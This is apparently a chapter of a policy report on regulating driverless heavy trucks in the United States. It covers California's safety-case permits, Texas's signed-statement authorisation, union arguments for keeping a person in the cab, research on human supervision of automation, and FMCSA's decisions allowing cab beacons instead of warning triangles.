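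A burst front tyre illustrates how such an argument works. A common tractor-trailer has a single tyre on each side of the front axle, so if one bursts at 65 miles an hour, the truck pulls sharply to that side. A trained driver holds the wheel, avoids braking hard and lets the truck slow down. A developer would have to show that its software copes as well. Its overall claim might be that a burst front tyre at up to 65 miles an hour does not create an unreasonable risk within the truck's operating conditions. The invented fragment below supports this claim with four smaller ones.

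| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Front tyres rarely burst | Wear and slow leaks come before many failures, and staff replace suspect tyres before a trip | Inspection records, pressure-sensor logs, a count of failures across the fleet |
| The system notices a burst in time | The steering pull and wheel speed change at once, even if the burst destroys the pressure sensor | Track recordings, including runs with the sensor disconnected |
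| The truck stays in its lane | The software steers against the pull and slows gently | 60 deliberate bursts on a track, with full and empty trailers on wet and dry surfaces, and no lane departure |
| The truck stops where others can see it | It moves to the shoulder, switches on its beacons and alerts remote staff | A survey of shoulders along the route, drills with remote staff |

If the true chance of leaving the lane after a burst were 5 per cent, the developer would still see 60 successes in a row about one time in 20. The track tests therefore support only the conclusion that the chance is less than about 5 per cent. If fleet records show one front-tyre burst in 10 million miles, the truck would leave its lane for this reason less than about once in 200 million miles. No developer could drive that far before deployment, so a safety case can support conclusions about rare events that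 road testing alone cannot.

A reviewer would look for the weak steps. The estimate depends on the burst rate, which might be lower while the fleet and its tyres are new than it will be in three years. A planned burst on a track may be gentler than one caused by debris on a bend. Some stretches of road, such as work zones, have no shoulder, so the developer would have to exclude them or argue that stopping in the lane there is an acceptable risk. The fragment also leaves out the risk that other cars will hit the strips of tread a burst leaves on the road.

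The DMV asks developers to describe how their evidence supports the argument, but not to submit the recordings of all 60 bursts. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it accepted that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". It may ask for more information and consult outside experts. The department also recognised that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so developers must explain which standards and methods they used. The DMV kept the requirement even though, according to Covington, some commenters objected that it went further than the industry's own definitions, such as the one in UL 4600, a published standard for the safety of autonomous products.

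Before deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the developer's testing shows no unreasonable risk. The previous standard was whether the vehicles were safe to operate on public roads. The new wording is more realistic, since no truck is free of risk, but the rules don't define how much risk is unreasonable.

### Reports and restrictions in California

After granting a permit, the DMV continues to collect monthly or quarterly data from developers on miles driven, collisions, hard braking, system failures, and immobilisations. An immobilisation occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to retrieve or drive it.

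California used to require a "disengagement" report whenever a test vehicle left automated mode. The DMV dropped these reports because it learned little about safety from them. They included cautious and routine takeovers, so a company whose drivers intervened early looked worse than one whose drivers waited. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. The new measure is more relevant, but it seems to let some software mistakes go unreported. If the software misjudges a merge while every part works normally, and the driver steps in, the company may decide that nothing malfunctioned and not report it.

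Short of suspending a permit, the DMV can limit a fleet's size, its hours, its area or the weather in which it runs, or order the company to put a test driver back in the cab. The company gets the restriction lifted by submitting data that show it has fixed the problem. Full suspension normally takes 30 days' notice, but the department can suspend or restrict a permit at once in several cases, including an imminent hazard or a company's misrepresentation of safety information. It may also immediately suspend vehicles under an open NHTSA recall of their driving system, or suspend a truck permit if FMCSA has ordered the carrier out of service.

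The permit gives the state something it can withdraw during an investigation, which neither a recall nor FMCSA's safety score provides. However, Covington notes that some of California's equipment requirements, such as the visual indicator that shows when the system is driving, may fall under NHTSA's authority and so be open to challenge.

### Texas and the company's word

Texas law already allowed vehicles to drive themselves with nobody aboard. In 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which added a requirement for state authorisation. Since 28 May 2026, a company that carries goods or passengers without a human driver has had to hold this authorisation. Operating without it is a criminal offence, and each day counts as a separate offence.

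The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles runs the scheme. To apply, a company gives its contact details, describes its vehicles, and acknowledges a statement that each vehicle meets six conditions. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists them: the vehicle can obey traffic law, carries a recording device, has a driving system that complies with federal law, can reach a minimal risk condition if that system fails, has a Texas title and registration, and has the required insurance. The company must also certify that it has given the Department of Public Safety, the state police agency, a plan explaining how firefighters, police and ambulance crews should deal with the vehicle.

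Very little of this is proof, since the company supplies no test results, mileage or safety case. According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the motor vehicle department must approve an application once it has verified that the required statements are included. Meeting the condition about federal law doesn't prove the software drives well either, because no federal standard sets how well it must drive. The emergency plan is the only substantial document about operations, and it goes to the police. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists plans from truck developers including Aurora, Bot Auto, Kodiak, Torc and Waabi, with one plan for Torc's 2023 vehicles and another for its newer ones.

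The recording device requirement is also modest. Texas law broadly defines the device as a manufacturer-installed feature that stores or transmits information, such as speed or braking, for use after a crash. California, by contrast, specifies what the recorder must capture.

| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before driverless freight | Miles, operating data and a safety case | Signed statements |
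| Grounds for approval | Complete application, and no unreasonable risk | Complete application |
| Fee | $3,600 for a first testing permit covering ten vehicles, $3,275 for deployment | None |
| Recorder | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years | A recording device |
| Changes to the operation | New approval for seven kinds of change | Notice within 30 days if application details change |
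| Immediate suspension | Imminent hazard, misrepresentation, open recall and other grounds | Missing or outdated documents |

Texas puts most of its effort into what happens on the road. Police enforce traffic law against automated vehicles as they do against others, and anyone can go online to check a company's authorisation or file a complaint. The state opened the complaint process when enforcement began, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The department says it is unlikely to act unless the vehicle's behaviour could cause serious bodily injury or death, so a truck that blocks a lane every morning would probably be left to the police.

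To suspend, revoke or restrict an authorisation on safety grounds, the department must find that a vehicle is not in safe operating condition and that its operation endangers the public, meaning it has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. The department must then give notice, set out its evidence and allow the company a reasonable time to correct the problem. The company keeps its authorisation if it certifies and explains a correction. Otherwise, the department issues a decision, which the company has ten days to contest, and the department then has ten days to review it. The suspension takes effect only after that. If the company appeals further and the state does not hold a hearing within 60 days, the company automatically gets its authorisation back.

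The law gives the department no emergency power to suspend an authorisation because a vehicle is dangerous. The department can act immediately only when a company fails to update its documents. An officer can still stop an individual truck, but a software fault is likely to be in every truck that runs the software. Companies can reasonably prefer this system, because it is quick to enter and protects them from arbitrary decisions. It also doesn't require the state to judge software it has no staff to assess. But the system is close to registration, and requires little proof of safety before deployment.

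### Federal plans and the United Nations regulation

NHTSA's planned notice on automated driving would go further towards a common test than either state has. According to the Unified Agenda, the agency expects eventually to identify "behavioral competencies", such as merging or giving way to an ambulance, and to require objective, practicable and repeatable tests of them. It also wants measures that predict safety and measures that track it afterwards. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described the work as an attempt to address mishaps involving automated vehicles.

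Repeatability is harder to achieve for driving than for brakes. A manufacturer can design a brake to pass a known test, and the brake will stop the truck on any similar road. Software that handles 50 known traffic scenes may fail in one the tests leave out. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described research on this problem, including simulation, objective ways to choose scenarios, and track tests that mix virtual and real objects. The agency is also studying independent recorders for cars and heavy vehicles, which would give it a trip record to compare with the developer's.

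A federal standard is probably years away, because a proposal and a final rule would have to follow the notice. Even then, manufacturers would presumably certify their own systems. Fischer calls the notice a possible first step towards mandatory certification. Such certification would supply the missing measure of driving skill without creating a federal permit.

NHTSA came closer to a review before deployment with AV STEP, a voluntary national programme that it proposed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies that joined would have submitted their safety processes to independent assessment and reported data to the agency while they operated. The programme seems to have stalled. It does not appear in Fischer's account of the September strategy's measures or in NHTSA's report to Congress, though that report covers only changes in the second half of 2025. The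 strategy promises new voluntary guidance instead, on subjects such as remote operation and software updates.

Other countries are more used to official approval. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, national authorities in Europe, Japan and elsewhere approve a type of vehicle before sale, and the other members accept the result. The United States stayed out of that agreement because its manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it belongs to a parallel 1998 agreement that produces global technical regulations. NHTSA helped shape the 2026 regulation on automated driving in the UN working party on automated vehicles. The working party's approach combines a safety case and an audit of the company's safety management with track tests, road tests and monitoring in service. A country that votes for a global regulation must consider adopting it but can decline. American supporters of prior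 proof can therefore cite the regulation as a model, but they can't use it to force the United States to adopt that approach. Meanwhile, the Department of Transportation is trying to persuade other countries to recognize self-certification.

### Do miles and documents measure safety?

Critics of permits say that California chose requirements that are easy to count and file. Ten trucks that each cover 100,000 miles a year would finish a testing phase in six months, whatever the results. The required mileage is the same whether a developer wants to use one dry interstate or a network of mountain roads. The rules set no crash rate that the developer must beat. A million miles also reveals little about deaths, because large trucks are in fatal crashes only once or twice per 100 million miles. And because the developer improves its software during testing, older versions will have driven many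 of those miles.

The quota may even delay improvements. If a developer wants to move its system to a truck with better brakes, it has to apply again and drive another 250,000 miles.

A written safety argument failed with worse results in 2006, when a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. Developers of driverless trucks also write their own safety cases and have strong commercial reasons to finish them. In September, Kodiak described its safety case for driverless long-haul trucks as 93 per cent complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), and planned to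 start commercial operations by the end of the year. The figure may be a fair account of the work done, but it does not show whether the remaining 7 per cent contains the hardest problem.

Supporters can concede most of this and still defend the permit. The supervised miles expose the system to real traffic while somebody aboard can still correct it, which is a cheap way to find common faults. They were never meant to prove that a truck is safer than a person. A developer that cannot complete 500,000 of these miles without repeated failures should not remove the driver, and the DMV will have the data to see those failures.

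The safety case also helps after a crash. A company that has signed a description of how its truck handles a burst tyre cannot easily say later that it never considered the hazard. Investigators can compare the document with what the truck did, and the DMV can suspend the permit if the company misled the agency. Texas would have only a signed statement that the truck could reach a minimal risk condition, with no account of how.

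The objection to mileage is the stronger of the two, but it is more an objection to the size of the quota than to supervised testing. California could require a set number of encounters with heavy rain, work zones and merging traffic, and new evidence when the software changes substantially. The strength of the objection to paper depends on who reviews the safety case. The Nimrod's safety case failed partly because nobody independent challenged it hard enough, and California allows the DMV to bring in outside experts but doesn't require it to. Industry has not rejected the rules. Kodiak said that they provide clarity while maintaining oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Heavy trucks were still in the first phase in September, so the DMV is unlikely to rule on a driverless deployment for some time. Until it does, developers can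 only guess how much risk it will consider unreasonable.

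## The case for keeping a person in the cab

The strongest opponents of driverless trucks don't think a permit or a carrier's general duties can replace the person at the wheel. The Teamsters, the union that represents many US freight drivers, want every self-driving truck to carry a human safety operator at all times. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents drivers who own their trucks, asks for less. According to its magazine, Land Line, it wants FMCSA to establish that the software can match a professional driver before relaxing the warning-triangle rule.

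Several other groups joined the dispute in 2023, when the developers Waymo and Aurora first asked to use beacons in place of triangles. *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), FMCSA's notice refusing the request, lists among the objectors the transport arm of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, the Amalgamated Transit Union, the Transport Workers Union and three road-safety groups that filed jointly. Another safety group, the Institute for Safer Trucking, backed the developers because setting out triangles beside fast traffic puts drivers in danger.

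These groups make four arguments, each of which would justify a different rule. The arguments concern the driver's duties besides driving, the lack of a driving standard, the weight of the truck, and jobs.

### The work besides driving

At about three in the morning on 3 April 2026, a truck driver named Wade Dickinson saw another truck overturn near Clinton, Illinois. He pulled over, ran about the length of a football field, climbed into the wreck and got the injured driver out. The man was bleeding heavily from the wrist, so Dickinson improvised a tourniquet and stayed with him for several minutes until emergency crews arrived. Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026), a news round-up, reported the rescue alongside the union's objections to California's new rules. A driverless truck on the same road could have avoided the wreck and called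 for help, but it would have had no one aboard to pull the driver out or give him first aid.

Drivers also look after their own trucks when something goes wrong. Federal rules require a fire extinguisher on board, but someone has to be there to use it. A driver can put out a small brake fire, tighten a strap or wave traffic away from spilled cargo. The Amalgamated Transit Union asked how a driverless truck would warn traffic if it had turned on its side, caught fire or lost electrical power. In a 2026 filing quoted in Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026), OOIDA's president, Todd Spencer, wrote that regulators need a reliable option for when complex systems fail, and that this "is exactly when human drivers matter most".

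Aurora partly accepts this argument. The company sometimes puts a roadside-assistance specialist in the back of the cab on longer routes, and sends one out if a truck with nobody aboard has a blown tyre, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). Outside help may be good enough on a busy highway between two cities, but it is much less useful for a fire in the desert an hour from the nearest depot.

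The argument supports having a capable person close to the truck, but that person need not be able to drive it. The safety benefit is also hard to estimate, because federal records cover crashes and violations, and a fire that a driver put out in time is unlikely to appear in either.

### No driving standard, and 80,000 pounds

The unions' argument about standards overlaps with the case for permits. The three road-safety groups stressed in 2023 that no performance standards existed for automated trucks, and none exists today. In March 2026 Spencer wrote to the House committee handling the SELF DRIVE Act, one of the bills to regulate automated vehicles nationally, and argued that it "fails to ensure the safe operation of driverless trucks" (The Trucker, 2026). OOIDA objected that companies would largely certify their own 80,000-pound trucks, with no independent federal check on their claims.

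OOIDA also questions the research behind those claims. In October 2025 comments to the Department of Transportation, it objected that studies often presume automated vehicles will be safer because they do well "under narrow and carefully controlled circumstances", as Land Line's *OOIDA tells regulators to pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle hype* (2025) reported. It asked the department to pay particular attention to heavy trucks in mixed traffic. The Teamsters also say that developers have not fully disclosed their safety data.

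This is a strong argument for a standard, and for keeping a person aboard until there is one, but a weaker argument for requiring a person permanently. If NHTSA wrote a demanding test and a truck passed it, that would answer most of OOIDA's objection but would not affect the Teamsters' demand.

The third argument concerns weight. Peter Finn, who co-chairs the union's California organisation, called driverless trucks far more dangerous than Waymo's robotaxis because they are up to 16 times heavier and travel at highway speed (Teamsters, 2026). The difference in energy is even greater than the difference in weight, because energy rises with the square of speed. A loaded truck at 65 miles an hour carries about 75 times the energy of a 5,000-pound robotaxi at 30. Nearly all the people killed in collisions between heavy trucks and cars are in the cars.

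A truck's weight makes errors more harmful whether software or a tired person is driving. That is a good reason to demand more proof from truck developers than from robotaxi companies, as California does with its mileage requirements, but it doesn't show that a person would drive the truck better.

### Jobs

The Teamsters describe self-driving trucks as an existential threat to their members' livelihoods. According to Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, the union warns in its lawsuit that the state's rules could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 employed drivers in California and affect a similar number of self-employed ones.

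Independent estimates are lower. In *Driverless?* (2018), a report for a labour research centre at Berkeley and a workers' advocacy group, the sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated that about 294,000 long-distance driving jobs were at risk nationwide, fewer than the lawsuit's figure for California alone. Viscelli counted only the long highway jobs that early systems could take over, while the lawsuit appears to include every tractor-trailer driver, even those who work around ports and cities. He also expected new local driving jobs at either end of the highway, but warned that many would be badly paid.

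Weather and geography matter as much as the job definition in determining how much of drivers' work could be automated. *Impact of Automation on Long Haul Trucking Operator-Hours in the United States* (Mohan and Vaishnav, 2022) used federal freight data to estimate the effect of automating only the highway part of each trip. If the trucks could run in all weather, automation could affect up to 94 per cent of long-haul drivers' hours. If they ran only in the southern states, where most developers were testing, the figure was 10 per cent. Aurora's routes are still in the south, but in February it released software that it says can handle the rain, fog and high winds that idled its fleet about 40 per cent of the time in 2025.

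So far the direct effect on jobs is small. Aurora had 109 trucks in May and planned to have 200 by the end of the year. If each truck did the work of two drivers by running day and night, those 200 would replace about 400 people. The carrier Hirschbach has signed a preliminary agreement to buy 500 more, with deliveries from 2027, and Aurora hopes to have thousands within five years.

Whether drivers' jobs count as a reason to keep a person in the cab depends on who is deciding. FMCSA may grant an exemption only if safety is likely to be at least equal to what it would be without the exemption, so drivers' livelihoods have no weight in that decision. A legislature may choose to protect jobs. California also requires its agencies to study the economic effects of major regulations, and the Teamsters have used that requirement to raise the issue of jobs in court.

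### Two vetoes and a lawsuit

In 2023 the California legislature passed Assembly Bill 316, which would have prohibited automated trucks over 10,000 pounds from operating without a trained human safety operator aboard. After several years of testing, the DMV would have reported to lawmakers, and it could have allowed driverless trucks only after they had held a hearing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that existing law already gave the state enough authority to regulate the trucks. The legislature passed a similar measure, Assembly Bill 2286, in 2024, and Newsom vetoed that too.

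At the time, the DMV already banned driverless heavy trucks. The bills would have stopped the department from lifting that ban on its own, as it did in April 2026. The Teamsters responded that a change this sweeping belonged in the legislature, "out in the open". They have a point, since lawmakers had voted twice to require a human operator and the DMV then adopted the opposite policy. But the legislature had given the DMV the job of regulating automated vehicles in a 2012 law, and it did not override either veto.

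Teamsters California sued on 5 August 2026 in Alameda County Superior Court. The suit names the DMV and several other state agencies and their leaders, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*. The union mainly claims that the DMV avoided a full economic study by using a shorter process meant for minor changes, whose first-year costs or benefits stay below $50 million. It also says that the DMV assumed the rules would not eliminate any jobs and failed to consider the danger to other motorists.

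The $50 million threshold is low for an industry of this size. It equals a year's pay for about 830 drivers at $60,000 each. However, developers must complete two testing phases before deployment, so the first year might involve almost no job losses. The outcome may depend on whether the court starts the year when the rules took effect or when driverless trucks can operate commercially. If the union wins, the court could order the DMV to repeal the rules. That would not require a human operator, and the DMV could adopt the same rules again after a proper study.

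The suit has not stopped testing. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the DMV issued its first truck permits within days. By early December, the court had apparently not ruled. Critics of the union see the case as an attempt to block progress. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (Dalton, R Street Institute, 2026) contrasts the suit with the union's history of adapting to new technology.

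Politics may decide the matter first, since Newsom's successor takes office in January 2027 and Xavier Becerra promised as a candidate for governor to reverse the rules. The Teamsters cite a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a human safety operator. Safety+Health's *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks* reports that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the US House of Representatives, said in April that he would keep fighting for the vetoed legislation.

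The two main trucking bills in Congress would allow trucks to run without a person in the cab, although the BUILD America 250 Act would keep a person aboard for hazardous loads and in vehicles that mainly carry minors.

### Aurora's observer

Aurora has tried having someone ride in the truck without driving it. On 1 May 2025 the company announced that its trucks were hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel, though an observer rode in the back on some trips. About two weeks later the observer moved to the driver's seat.

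Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote in a blog post that PACCAR had asked for a person in the seat "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". PACCAR makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks and supplied the vehicles. The post, *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025), did not identify the parts and maintained that the trucks could operate safely without the change. A company spokesperson denied that any safety concern or newly found technical fault prompted the change. PACCAR's caution is still easy to understand, because it must recall its trucks if they prove defective, and a failure in a prototype part would be its problem as much as Aurora's.

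Reports differed on what the observer could do. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed. Aurora told the trade press that observers "do not operate or intervene" while the truck is in driverless mode. Their job was to watch, and to help get the truck moving again if it pulled over, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025). Both accounts may be accurate, since a person in front of a working steering wheel can presumably grab it even if that isn't part of the job. But Aurora's account is the better guide to what it trained and expected observers to do.

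Whether the person in the cab is an observer or a safety driver affects their working hours. John Sova, an inspection specialist at CVSA, told Overdrive that the hours-of-service limits would apply to a safety driver who is there to take over, but not to an observer who has no interaction with the vehicle. Aurora agrees that observers may exceed the driving limit, but says that they hold commercial licences and so remain subject to on-duty time rules. Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) raised the question because the route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, and a person driving at 60 miles an hour for the full 11 hours covers only 660. Aurora said its trucks on that route would follow the hours rules for now while an observer was aboard.

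Sova and Aurora were interpreting rules written for drivers, and FMCSA may settle the point when it redefines "driver". Navistar, a truck maker, told the agency that a person who only performs tasks such as checking cargo should not count as a driver just for riding along (FreightWaves, *Driverless trucks debated ahead of proposed regulations*).

Aurora ended the arrangement on its newer trucks in July 2026. It bought tractors from another manufacturer, International, and had a contractor fit them with its system, and nobody sits in the front. A roadside specialist sometimes rides in the back, but Aurora says that person is "not there to drive or to supervise the driving", according to Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, said on 28 July that his company still had "no plans to take the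 driver out" for now, according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). Kodiak plans to remove the observer from its trucks between Dallas and Houston by the end of the year.

A person sat in the seat for 14 months because a supplier had asked for it. No Texas or federal rule required it, and Aurora didn't need a regulator's permission to remove that person when it found another supplier.

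### How well people watch a machine drive

Both the safety operator the Teamsters want and the test driver California requires would spend most of the day watching software drive. People are bad at this, and they get worse as the software improves, because they stop expecting failures when they almost never see one.

The best evidence comes from a test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), in which 76 people supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. After about 30 minutes the car approached a stationary vehicle or a rubbish bag that the system would not avoid. Twenty-one people, or 28 per cent, hit it. The researchers had told some of them about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Those who crashed were looking at the obstacle when they hit it, but had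 not understood in time that they needed to act.

With so few participants, the true share could be anywhere from about 19 to 39 per cent. The participants were in cars, and professional truck drivers might do better. But the participants had supervised the system for only half an hour, and a trucker may drive for 11 hours. In a real case in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety operator had been looking at a phone.

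The findings weaken the case for a permanent safety operator, but they also weaken the developers' position, since developers rely on safety drivers to make testing safe. They have little bearing on the case for an attendant who is there to fight fires, check loads and help at crashes. The attendant could sleep while the truck drives and wake when it stops. FMCSA has proposed a simulator study of how people and Level 4 trucks might share a trip in this way, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

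Drivers respond to the evidence by proposing to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the software monitors. One driver, Wood, wrote to Congress about a 2026 Kenworth whose automatic brakes had slammed on when there was no threat. Wood had to override them, and concluded that the safest course is to keep a qualified driver in the truck and use the technology "as assistance and backup" (Overdrive, *Trucker to Congress*). A person who is driving has to pay attention, and software does not get bored while monitoring the person. The arrangement also suits the unions because it preserves the driver's whole job.

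Supporters of a safety operator can also point out that 55 of the 76 people on the test track avoided the obstacle. Even an inattentive person will prevent some crashes that would happen with an empty cab, as long as the developer doesn't release weaker software because somebody is there to catch mistakes. But a safety operator who must be ready to take over needs rest like any other driver. The truck would have to stop after 11 hours or carry a second person, and the carrier would lose most of what it hoped to gain from automation. An attendant would let the truck keep moving, but the carrier would still have to pay somebody to ride in it.

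## What counts as equal safety: the warning-triangle decisions

FMCSA's decisions on warning triangles are the fullest record of how it judges a machine's substitute for a driver's work. A driverless truck has nobody to set out the triangles. In December 2024 the agency refused to let developers use flashing lights on the cab instead. In October 2025 it allowed the lights for three months, and a year later for five years. The studies comparing lights with triangles were the same for all three decisions.

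### The duty and the legal test

The rule on stopped trucks requires the driver to turn on the hazard flashers and put out either three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (hand-lit flares). If the truck is within 500 feet of a bend or hilltop, the driver must place a device in that direction, at least 100 feet from the truck, so that people see the warning before they see the truck. Another rule requires a truck's outside lamps to burn steadily, so flashing beacons need permission under that rule too.

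A warning triangle is useful largely because it stands well behind the truck. On a divided highway, one is placed 200 feet back. A car at 65 miles an hour covers 95 feet a second, so its driver gets about two seconds more warning from that triangle than from a light on the trailer's rear doors. A beacon on the cab is some 60 feet farther forward than the doors, so to give the same warning it has to be visible from about 260 feet farther away than the triangle. A bright light on a straight road at night is easily visible from that far, but one beyond a sharp bend may not be.

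To get an exemption under the equal-safety test, an applicant must analyse the effect on safety and describe its countermeasures. FMCSA must then publish the request and take public comments. A waiver is quicker because the law does not require public comment, but it lasts at most three months. FMCSA must also find that the waiver serves the public interest and covers a unique, non-emergency event of limited scope.

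The test requires that equal safety be likely, not proven. It also depends on what would happen without the exemption. A developer that could not use beacons would have to keep someone aboard to set out triangles, or not run the truck. The natural comparison is therefore between a beacon and a person walking along the shoulder with triangles, and it should include the danger to that person.

### Two studies of passing drivers

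With the joint request that FMCSA published in March 2023, Waymo and Aurora each submitted a study from the previous year.

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute carried out Waymo's study on a closed test track. It observed 48 drivers, half by day and half by night, as they came upon a stopped truck on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, or on the shoulder after a curve. The truck had triangles around it or beacons mounted 110 inches above the ground. The researchers noted whether drivers detected the truck, recognised that it had stopped and responded properly.

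Eight of the ten participants who said which device better signalled a stopped truck chose triangles, although the researchers concluded that participants preferred beacons. Beacons did worst after the curve in daylight, where nine of 12 drivers detected and recognised the truck, compared with all 12 with triangles. If the two devices were equally good, all three misses would fall on the beacon side by chance about one time in nine. That is weak evidence against beacons, though it comes from a place where one would expect a fixed light to do badly.

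Aurora parked a truck on the right shoulder of Interstate 45 in Texas and used sensors on it to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles behaved. The motorists did not know about the study. Staff ran the beacons for eight minutes, then replaced them with triangles for another eight. They did this in eight scenarios, by day and by night on a straight stretch, a left curve, a right curve and beyond the crest of a hill. Aurora reported that similar shares of motorists responded to each device, at similar distances, and that similar shares moved over to leave more room.

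Overall, the beacons drew a response 2.75 per cent higher than the triangles did, but the triangles did better in five of the eight scenarios: the straight road by day and by night, the left curve by day, and the right curve and the crest by night.

This count is less damaging than it looks, because eight coin tosses will give five or more heads over a third of the time. If the curves or the crest had hidden the beacons, the beacons should have done worse there at both times of day, and they didn't. With even traffic, about 440 vehicles would have passed in each eight-minute run. If half of them responded, sampling error alone could shift the difference between two runs by six or seven percentage points either way. This also limits what Aurora can conclude, because a sample of this size could easily hide a real shortfall of a few points.

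Neither study included a truck with no warning device. A stopped truck is large and its hazard flashers are on, so motorists may have been slowing down or moving over for the truck itself. In that case, beacons and triangles would draw equal responses even if neither had any effect. The Motor Vehicle Lighting Supplier Safety Institute, an industry body, raised this gap in its comments, and FMCSA agreed.

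Aurora could have filled this gap with one more eight-minute run in each scenario, adding only 64 minutes at the roadside. Trucks already stand in that condition after every breakdown, while the driver fetches the triangles.

### The refusal of December 2024

FMCSA received 51 comments. Twenty-five supported the request, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. The National Fraternal Order of Police supported it as a way to collect data for a new rule covering all trucks. The objectors included the unions, OOIDA and an association of tow operators. Some feared that the public would grow used to flashing lights and stop noticing them, or would not know what they meant. The Transport Workers Union wanted larger studies that could support a new standard.

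The companies replied in two and a half pages. They said that lights high on the cab were visible on bends, that two separate electrical supplies would keep the lights on in a power failure, and that beacons would come on at once, whereas triangles might take ten minutes to set up. They offered no further evidence.

FMCSA mainly faulted the request for being too broad. The companies wanted an exemption for themselves and all similar companies, anywhere in the country. The exemption would have covered at least one light on each side, "at some point" on or above the top of the mirrors, and any other arrangement that worked equally well. The agency objected to exempting "unspecified carriers using unspecified equipment on unspecified vehicles". It said it could not monitor such an exemption and feared that operators would decide for themselves that their own lights qualified.

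It also found the evidence insufficient. The tests ran the beacons on the road for only about 64 minutes, and neither report described the weather. The curves seemed gentle, and one had a posted limit of 75 miles an hour. In both studies people appear to have switched on the lights, so the tests did not show whether the driving software would switch them on, or how soon. Nobody had tested trailers of different heights. The rear-facing lights also sit at the front of the vehicle, so a motorist behind might see the trailer before the beacon.

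FMCSA said that a company could apply again with better-defined beacons, named carriers and specific locations. Aurora sued instead, claiming that the decision was blocking progress in autonomous trucking.

### Four waivers and an exemption

A new administration took office in January 2025, and that October Aurora got a waiver. The trade site Truck Drivers US reported that the company planned to drop its lawsuit, so a court probably never considered whether the refusal was sound. Aurora's announcement, *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025), compared the lights to those on emergency and construction vehicles.

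FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* replaced the loose description with a specification. The beacons had to be amber, meet a published brightness standard, and flash at a different rate from the hazard lights. They had to sit at least 100 inches above the ground, no lower than the top of the mirrors and below the top of the cab. The vehicle could be up to 122 inches wide including the lights and mountings. The lights could therefore stick out about ten inches on each side of a standard 102-inch trailer, which lets a motorist behind a tall trailer see them. The beacons also needed backup power.

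Trucks under the waiver had to run mainly on interstates, using other roads only when necessary and only within the system's operating conditions. They could not pull tanks, double trailers or triple trailers, or carry passengers or hazardous materials. The beacons had to come on within ten minutes of a stop, the same time a driver has to set out triangles, even though the companies had told FMCSA that theirs would light at once.

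Other carriers could join by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that they had the beacons and would meet the terms. They could start after one business day, or sooner if FMCSA acknowledged the certification. The procedure resembles Texas's signed statements in that no official examines the beacons first. By April 2026 only Kodiak had joined.

The waiver also overrode conflicting state rules on this one duty for interstate trips, and FMCSA did not have to wait for Congress to settle the larger argument about human drivers to do this.

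FMCSA renewed the waiver in January, April and July 2026, and the last renewal, *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), ran to 9 October. FMCSA had promised in the original terms to reissue the waiver unless the carrier broke the conditions or a safety problem emerged. The four consecutive waivers gave Aurora a year, under a law that limits each waiver to three months and to unique events. FMCSA called the event unique because no truck had previously operated without a driver who could set out the devices. That reason was weak by the fourth waiver, though the short terms let the agency see reports before committing for longer.

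In April, Aurora applied for a five-year exemption. It asked to add double and triple trailers and tankers carrying non-hazardous loads, and suggested that FMCSA consider beacons for trucks with human drivers. According to CDLLife's report on the public comments, the Texas Trucking Association supported the application and made a similar suggestion, while one critic warned that people might not recognise a stopped vehicle until they were dangerously close.

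FMCSA granted the exemption from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. Other carriers can again join by written notice, according to *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026). The time limit for lighting the beacons fell from ten minutes to five. Carriers must report once a year, and within five days of a crash that happens while the beacons are on or should be on. The exemption still excludes passengers and hazardous loads.

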